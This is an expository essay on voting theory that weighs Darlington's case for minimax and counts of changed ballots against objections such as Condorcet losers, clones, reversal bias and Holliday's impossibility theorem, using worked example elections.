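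Darlington accepts that Condorcet-Hare resists strategic voting better than minimax, but doubts that strategic voters would gain much under either rule. He simulated 100,000 elections, each with five candidates, 1,000 voters and a Condorcet winner. Everyone who preferred the main challenger then ranked the Condorcet winner last. The Condorcet winner lost 65,861 times under minimax, compared with about 39,500 under Condorcet-Hare. But the challenger won only 32,725 of the elections that the Condorcet winner lost under minimax. In the rest, another candidate won, usually one the strategic voters liked less than the original winner.

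This would discourage voters acting without a plan. A party with good polls might do better, because it could ask just enough supporters to bury the Condorcet winner and choose which candidate they should rank higher instead.

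## What else could matter besides the number of changes?

Darlington's concession would apply to an election in which A needs 99 vote changes, B needs 100 and other factors might favour B.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 400 | ABC |
| 399 | BCA |
| 198 | CAB |

A beats B by 199 votes, B beats C by 601, and C beats A by 197. A therefore needs 99 changed ballots, B needs 100, and C needs 301. All four counts elect A, because they always agree with three candidates and an odd number of voters. But B has much broader support. Only 198 voters rank B last, while 399 rank A last, and B has 1,198 Borda points to A's 998.

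If only the number of changes matters, A must win. A more cautious view is that the candidate who needs the fewest changes must win only when the gap is large, as in the village's mayoral election with 605 voters, where D needs one changed ballot and every other candidate needs more than 100. That view still allows B to win here. A third view treats the number of changes as one factor among several, so other factors could outweigh it even in the village. Darlington's concession rules out the first view, but his criterion of sensitivity to vote changes still requires D to win in the village.

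### Losing to everyone

D is an awkward winner because it is both a Condorcet loser and an absolute loser. In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) lists the election of either kind of candidate among the main voting paradoxes, and recommends Copeland's or Kemeny's rule instead of minimax. According to Darlington, Felsenthal wrote in a revised version, *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Procedures for Electing a Single Candidate* (2012), that both results are widely regarded as "especially intolerable", and dismissed minimax because of them.

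One reason to object to electing a Condorcet loser is that such a candidate can win only because of who else is standing. Holliday (2026) suggests this reason in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, though he doesn't consider it decisive. In the village, D would lose if any one of the other three withdrew, because the cycle would disappear and one of the remaining two would beat everybody.

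Darlington first replied, in 2018, that such winners are extremely rare. He simulated a million random elections for each number of candidates from three to ten, with 75 voters per election. Minimax elected a Condorcet loser in two of the eight million elections and never elected an absolute loser. This makes the objection less urgent, but it also means a rule barring Condorcet losers would hardly ever change the winner.

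He also argued that both labels leave out relevant information. Counting last places leaves out D's 302 first places, nearly three times as many as anyone else's, and counting defeats doesn't show that D lost each contest by one vote. As a fuller measure of support, he took each candidate's Borda points and added one point for every first place.

| Candidate | Borda points | With the extra points |
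|---|---|---|
| A | 908 | 1,009 |
| B | 909 | 1,010 |
| C | 907 | 1,008 |
| D | 906 | 1,208 |

The extra points move D from last place to first, with a wide lead. The Borda totals are so close that even a fiftieth of a point for each first place would put D ahead.

But this is weak support for D. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) explains that Borda's rule is the only one based on points for each rank that never elects a Condorcet loser, so any other scale, including Darlington's, will sometimes elect one. Darlington's scale also does not make A win the nine-voter election (three ABCD ballots, one ADBC, three CDBA and two DBCA). A and D each score 16, B scores 14, and C wins with 17.

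A better reply is that a candidate who needs few changes can be an absolute loser only by a narrow margin. If X needs k changed ballots and there are n voters, fewer than n/2 + k of them rank X last. Otherwise, every rival would beat X by at least 2k votes, and X would need more than k changes. In the village, D would have a majority of first places if a single voter moved D from last place to first.

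But this reply creates a difficulty for anyone who accepts Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet-consistent rule has to elect a candidate who beats every rival, even if only by one vote each. Someone who treats one vote as decisive in that case needs to explain why it should matter so little when D loses every contest by one vote.

### A majority that agrees on whom to reject

The 303 villagers who rank D last disagree about the park, but they all prefer A, B and C to D. Under the mutual majority criterion, if more than half the voters prefer every candidate in a group to every candidate outside it, a candidate from the group must win. D's victory violates this criterion.

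It also violates Tideman's condition about clones, which are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, with no outsider in between. A, B and C are clones. If A were D's only opponent, A would win by 303 to 302, but D wins once B and C enter the race. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) explains that this seems wrong because, if an option deserves to win when it stands alone, a member of its group should still win after similar options are added.

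In 2016 Darlington replied that Tideman's definition of clones is too broad, because nobody would ordinarily call two candidates clones if one beat the other by two to one, as happens among A, B and C. He proposed also requiring the margin between any two clones to be smaller than any margin between a clone and an outsider. He said minimax would then satisfy the clone condition.

He was right about this. Every clone has the same margin against a given outsider, because no voter ranks the outsider between two clones. If an outsider beats the clones, each clone loses to that outsider by more than it loses to any other clone, so adding clones leaves everyone's largest defeat unchanged. If the clones beat all the outsiders, every outsider has a larger defeat than any clone does, so a clone wins.

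The stricter definition doesn't answer the objection based on mutual majority, though. The 303 villagers can agree that A, B and C would each be better than D even if they don't think the three are alike.

No rule can meet this objection and also guarantee a winner who needs few changes. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if a rule always elects from the Smith set, satisfies mutual majority, or satisfies Tideman's clone condition, its winner can need many times as many swaps as the candidate who needs the fewest, and that multiple can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters. In the village, D needs three swaps however many voters there are, while the other candidates' counts grow with the electorate.

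### The same winner from reversed ballots

*On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) repeats a story by Donald Saari and Steven Barney about a departmental election. Everyone lists three candidates from best to worst, but the chair, who expected the opposite order, counts each last choice as a first choice. When the department discovers the mistake and recounts, the same person wins. The voters would presumably doubt the counting method.

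Minimax can't produce this result with three candidates. In a three-candidate cycle, the winner X has the smallest defeat. If we reverse the ballots, X beats the candidate who had beaten X, and that candidate now has the smallest defeat. Bubboloni and Gori prove that minimax also can't produce it with three voters or fewer, with four candidates and four, five or seven voters, or with five candidates and five voters. With any other numbers of candidates and voters, the same candidate can be the sole winner under both the original and the reversed ballots.

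This often happens because the winner is a Condorcet loser, who becomes the Condorcet winner when we reverse the ballots. But it can also happen when there is no Condorcet loser. Suppose one of the three CDBA voters in the nine-voter election votes CDAB instead. A now beats B by one vote and still loses to C and D by one vote each. B, C and D still form a cycle in which each loses by 3. A's largest defeat is smaller than any other candidate's, so A wins. If we reverse all nine ballots, A beats C and D by one vote each and loses to B by one. The cycle runs the other way, but B, C and D each still lose by 3, so A wins again.

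It makes sense that A wins again when the ballots are reversed, because all of A's contests are close. With either set of ballots, A is close to beating everyone and close to losing to everyone. The other candidates each suffer a clear defeat whichever way the cycle runs. Borda's method and Copeland's rule avoid this kind of result because they balance victories against defeats, whereas minimax uses only each candidate's largest defeat. In Darlington's simulations, the candidate who won both ways was sometimes closest to the voters on average.

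Apart from the cases that involve a Condorcet loser, then, reversal is a weak objection to counting changes.

### Large changes of mind and small ones

Counting swaps and counting changed ballots can both give a trivial reordering the same weight as a complete conversion, as with Darlington's changes from ABCD to CBAD and DABC. In the village, D needs one conversion, with a voter moving D from last place to first. A needs 101 voters to change, but each would only have to swap A with C, who is directly above A on all 403 ballots that prefer C. Preferring A on these grounds would mean treating one conversion as a bigger change than 101 such swaps. In the nine-voter election, A's one conversion can reasonably count for more than B's two swaps. The objection is therefore strongest when the counts are nearly equal, and much weaker when one candidate needs a hundred times as many changes as another.

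Ranked ballots don't show which changes are large. Ratings could, since a voter might score A, B and C similarly and D much lower. But voters would have a strong reason to exaggerate. Darlington describes an election under range voting in which one candidate leads by 10% when everyone votes sincerely, but 1% of the voters can reverse the result by voting strategically.

### Contests already won

B's 601-vote victory over C in the election with 997 voters adds nothing to B's score. All four counts measure how far a candidate is from winning every contest, so a candidate gets no credit for winning by more than necessary.

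Darlington himself argues elsewhere that such results are relevant. He imagines a race with ten candidates in which A beats B by one vote, but B beats the other eight by much larger margins than A does. He thinks it is not obvious that we should ignore those eight contests. This is an argument against independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the winner must never change when a losing candidate withdraws. He says losing candidates provide a standard of comparison for the others.

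In 2017 he tested this idea by inventing two rules that choose between a pair of candidates using only their results against everyone else. He compared each rule with majority judgment under 12 sets of conditions. When the new rule and majority judgment disagreed, the new rule chose the better candidate more often in 21 of the 24 comparisons. On average, it chose the better candidate in 58% of disagreements.

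This evidence also counts against Darlington's preferred rule. If A beats all nine rivals in his example, A is the Condorcet winner, and every way of counting vote changes elects A, however impressive B's other victories are. A supporter of Borda would make the same argument for B.

The available methods that count the other contests have their own problems. In Darlington's simulations, minimax usually chose a better candidate than Black's rule when they disagreed. Borda's method is also vulnerable to burying, because voters can increase a favourite's lead over a serious rival by ranking that rival below candidates they like even less.

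### Darlington's change of mind

In 2016 Darlington listed ten criteria that he thought voters should discard because they conflict with minimum change, Condorcet consistency or majority rule. The list included the bans on electing Condorcet losers and absolute losers, the mutual majority and clone criteria, and the requirement that a winner not also win when every ballot is reversed. In his 2018 paper he still rejected objections based on the loser and reversal criteria.

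By 2022 he had accepted Tideman's suggestion to apply minimax only within the Smith set. This prevents a Condorcet loser from winning and satisfies the mutual majority criterion. It doesn't change the largest defeat of any remaining candidate, because nobody in the Smith set loses to anyone outside it. Markus Schulze pointed out to him that some reversals remain possible. In the nine-voter election with one altered ballot, all four candidates belong to the Smith set, so A still wins both ways.

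The new rule fails the criterion that Darlington invented to defend the old one. D is outside the village's Smith set, so D has to lose even if we add a million voters to every group. The criterion is not on the 2022 paper's list of properties a good rule should have.

He supported the change with two simulations of four-candidate elections. With five voters, it took just over a million trials to find 1,000 in which the old and new versions chose different winners, and the new version's winner had the smaller average distance from the voters in 849 of them. With 25 voters, it took almost 46 million trials to find 1,000 differences, and the new version's winner was closer in 752.

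The small number of voters limits what these results can show. In a cycle of three candidates, each voter agrees with at most two of the three majorities and disagrees with at least one, so each adds at most one vote to the sum of the three margins. That sum therefore can't exceed the number of voters. With five voters, at least two candidates in the cycle must lose by a single vote. The largest defeat of a candidate outside the Smith set can equal theirs but can't be smaller. The 1,000 differences must therefore all have depended on how the old version broke ties.

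With 25 voters, the smallest of the three defeats has a margin of at most 7 votes, so the winner inside the Smith set never needed more than four changed ballots. The excluded candidate needed at least one, so every choice in this test was between candidates at most three changes apart. The results support looking beyond the number of changes when the gap is that small, but they give no evidence about the village, where the gap is a hundred.

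### Holliday's theorem

Barring Condorcet losers has another cost, because a new first-place vote can make a winner lose once minimax is restricted to the Smith set. Holliday's paper shows that this is not an accident of Darlington's rule. With five candidates, no voting rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- A Condorcet winner always wins alone.
- A Condorcet loser never wins.
- If X wins, X still wins after one more voter arrives who ranks X alone in first place.
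- If several candidates tie, a single new voter could make any one of them the only winner.

Every three of these are compatible, and a known rule gives up only the remaining one.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Borda | Always electing the Condorcet winner |
| Minimax | Never electing a Condorcet loser |
| Ranked pairs | Never punishing a winner for a new first-place vote |
| Split Cycle, published by Holliday and Eric Pacuit in 2023 | Letting one voter break any tie |

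The election with 997 voters shows the main step in the proof. Suppose that a Condorcet-consistent rule elects B because of B's broader support, and that 198 more people then vote BAC. A's lead over B falls from 199 votes to 1, and A's 197-vote loss to C becomes a 1-vote win. A is now the Condorcet winner and must be elected, so B's new supporters have made B lose. If a Condorcet-consistent rule elects B because of the "other factors" in Darlington's concession, then additional first-place votes can sometimes make a winner lose. Brandt and colleagues use similar reasoning in their argument for minimax with three candidates.

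In general, if Y beats X by more than anyone beats Y, adding the right number of voters who rank X first and Y second will make Y the Condorcet winner. So a rule that meets the first and third conditions can't elect X, as long as the margins aren't too close together. Holliday calls X defensible if no such Y exists.

His proof starts with 219 voters and five candidates.

| Number of voters | Ballot |
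|---|---|
| 69 | DACEB |
| 64 | EBACD |
| 46 | BCAED |
| 20 | CDEBA |
| 18 | DBACE |
| 2 | EDCBA |

D loses to every other candidate, but its largest defeat is by 41 votes, to C. The largest defeats of the others are 81 for A, 91 for B, 83 for C and 87 for E, so minimax elects D. Only A and D are defensible. B is not, for example, because E beats B by 91 and nobody beats E by more than 87. A rule that always elects a defensible candidate and never elects a Condorcet loser must therefore elect A.

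Suppose 26 new voters join and rank A first. A must still win, and if A is tied, one more voter can make A the only winner. Next, remove seven voters who rank D first. If D won without them, D would also have to win when they came back, but only A wins when they are present. So D can't win the smaller election. B and D are the only defensible candidates in it, so B wins alone.

Holliday then does the same with B, adding voters who rank B first and one more voter to break any tie, and removing some voters who rank D first. Once again D can't win, but D is now the only defensible candidate, so no rule can satisfy all four conditions. This result still holds if a larger fixed number of voters can break ties, because we can multiply all the ballots by that number and repeat the argument.

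The theorem does not apply to elections with three or fewer candidates, where minimax meets all four conditions. Holliday leaves the case of four candidates open. Minimax meets the last condition only if ballots allow ties. Suppose A is tied with three candidates who form a cycle. A new voter who ranks A first and the others in strict order must rank at least one of the three above the candidate who beats it. This reduces that candidate's largest defeat as well as A's, so the two remain tied. If the voter can rank the other three equally, only A's largest defeat shrinks, and A wins.

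Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, but it thus has a real benefit in return. Dodgson's method lacks that benefit: it can elect Condorcet losers, and new first-place votes for a winner can make that winner lose. In Darlington's election with 25 voters (ten ABCDEF ballots, eight BCDEFA and seven CDEFAB), Dodgson's method elects B. If six more people vote BACDEF, A beats B by 3 and everyone else by 1, so B loses. Young's method has both faults too, as its earlier examples with nine and ten voters show.

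Restricting minimax to the Smith set also does less harm than the theorem might suggest. Holliday thinks the third condition is too strong to be a minimum requirement, and finds it more plausible to require only that a winner never lose because a new voter ranks that candidate first and leaves all the others unranked. Minimax within the Smith set meets this weaker requirement. A ballot for X alone does not affect the contests between the other candidates, so it can't bring anyone new into the Smith set or reduce any other candidate's largest defeat. When a first-place vote does backfire, it is because of how the new voter ranks the remaining candidates.

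### Filtering first, then counting

Darlington's revised rule lets the number of changes decide only after a filter has removed some candidates. Dodgson's 1876 procedure had the same order.

With four candidates and an odd number of voters, this filter also makes the counts agree whenever it removes someone. The Smith set then contains either one candidate or three, and with three the counts always agree. In the nine-voter election, removing A leaves three ballots ranking the others BCD, three CDB and three DBC, so B, C and D tie under every count.

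Another benefit of removing candidates outside the Smith set before counting is that these hopeless candidates can't influence the result. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) calls this property independence of Smith-dominated alternatives.

The drawback is that a tiny change can turn an excluded candidate into the winner. In the nine-voter election, the filter removes A. But if one CDBA voter swaps the last two names, A beats B by one vote, all four candidates enter the Smith set, and minimax elects A. A milder filter that removed only absolute losers would have a similar problem. In the earlier election with 19 voters, ten ranked A last. After a supporter of the winner, B, arrived and voted BACD, A was last on only half the ballots, so the filter would no longer remove A, and A would defeat B.

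Green-Armytage keeps the filter but replaces the count with a chance for candidates to withdraw. In his Dodgson-Hare method, officials elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise they remove everyone outside the Smith set and let any remaining candidate withdraw. If the cycle continues, people vote again, and officials remove the candidate with the fewest first-place votes unless further withdrawals have resolved the cycle. In his simulations, which assume that candidates withdraw when doing so would help elect someone they prefer, this method was vulnerable to strategic voting less often than 14 others.

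The village would be a hard case for this method. Once D is out, A and B each have 202 first places and C has 201. If nobody withdrew or changed their vote, officials would remove C, and A would beat B. But B's supporters prefer C to A, so B could withdraw and make C the winner. A's supporters prefer B to C, which gives A a reason to withdraw before B does. The method may work well when insincere votes cause the cycle, but when the voters' sincere preferences form a cycle, the candidates' reasons to withdraw can form one too.

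### Counting first, then comparing the closest candidates

One could instead start with the count and use other factors only when several candidates need nearly the same number of changes. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that when candidates' swap counts are very similar, it is "not crucial", from Dodgson's point of view, which of them wins. Their point is about approximate methods of computing the count, but it also supports letting something else decide near ties.

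A rule could shortlist every candidate who needs at most 10% more changed ballots than the lowest number, and then elect the one with the most Borda points. This rule would still be Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner needs no changes and 10% more than zero is zero, so nobody else would make the shortlist. Shortlisting everyone within ten changes of the lowest number would not be Condorcet-consistent, because a candidate with more Borda points than the Condorcet winner could also make the shortlist. Using Borda points for the shortlist and the number of changes for the final choice gives quite different results.

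| Election | Fewest changed ballots | Smith set first, then changes | Shortlist by changes, then Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 997 voters | A | A | B |
| The village, 605 voters | D | A and B tie | D |
| Nine voters | A | B, C and D tie | A |

The shortlist produces the result that Darlington's concession allows for in the first election, and keeps D as the winner in the village. But it doesn't protect the nine voters from an absolute loser, because two changes is 100% more than one, even though the difference is only one ballot. A rule could use both a percentage and a minimum number of ballots, but it would then need an exception to protect Condorcet winners.

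Any such limit is also somewhat arbitrary. If the limit is 10% and the lowest number of changes is 100, a candidate who needs 110 can win on Borda points, but one who needs 111 cannot be considered. Because this rule elects B in the first election, adding 198 BAC voters would still make B lose.

The most cautious version uses other factors only to break exact ties. Darlington's revised rule compares the tied candidates' second-largest margins of defeat, then their third-largest, and so on. If we treat victories as negative defeats, this breaks the tie between A and B in the village after the filter has removed D. B wins because B beat C by 203 votes, while A beat B by only 201. A candidate's victories therefore affect the result only when the largest defeats are equal.
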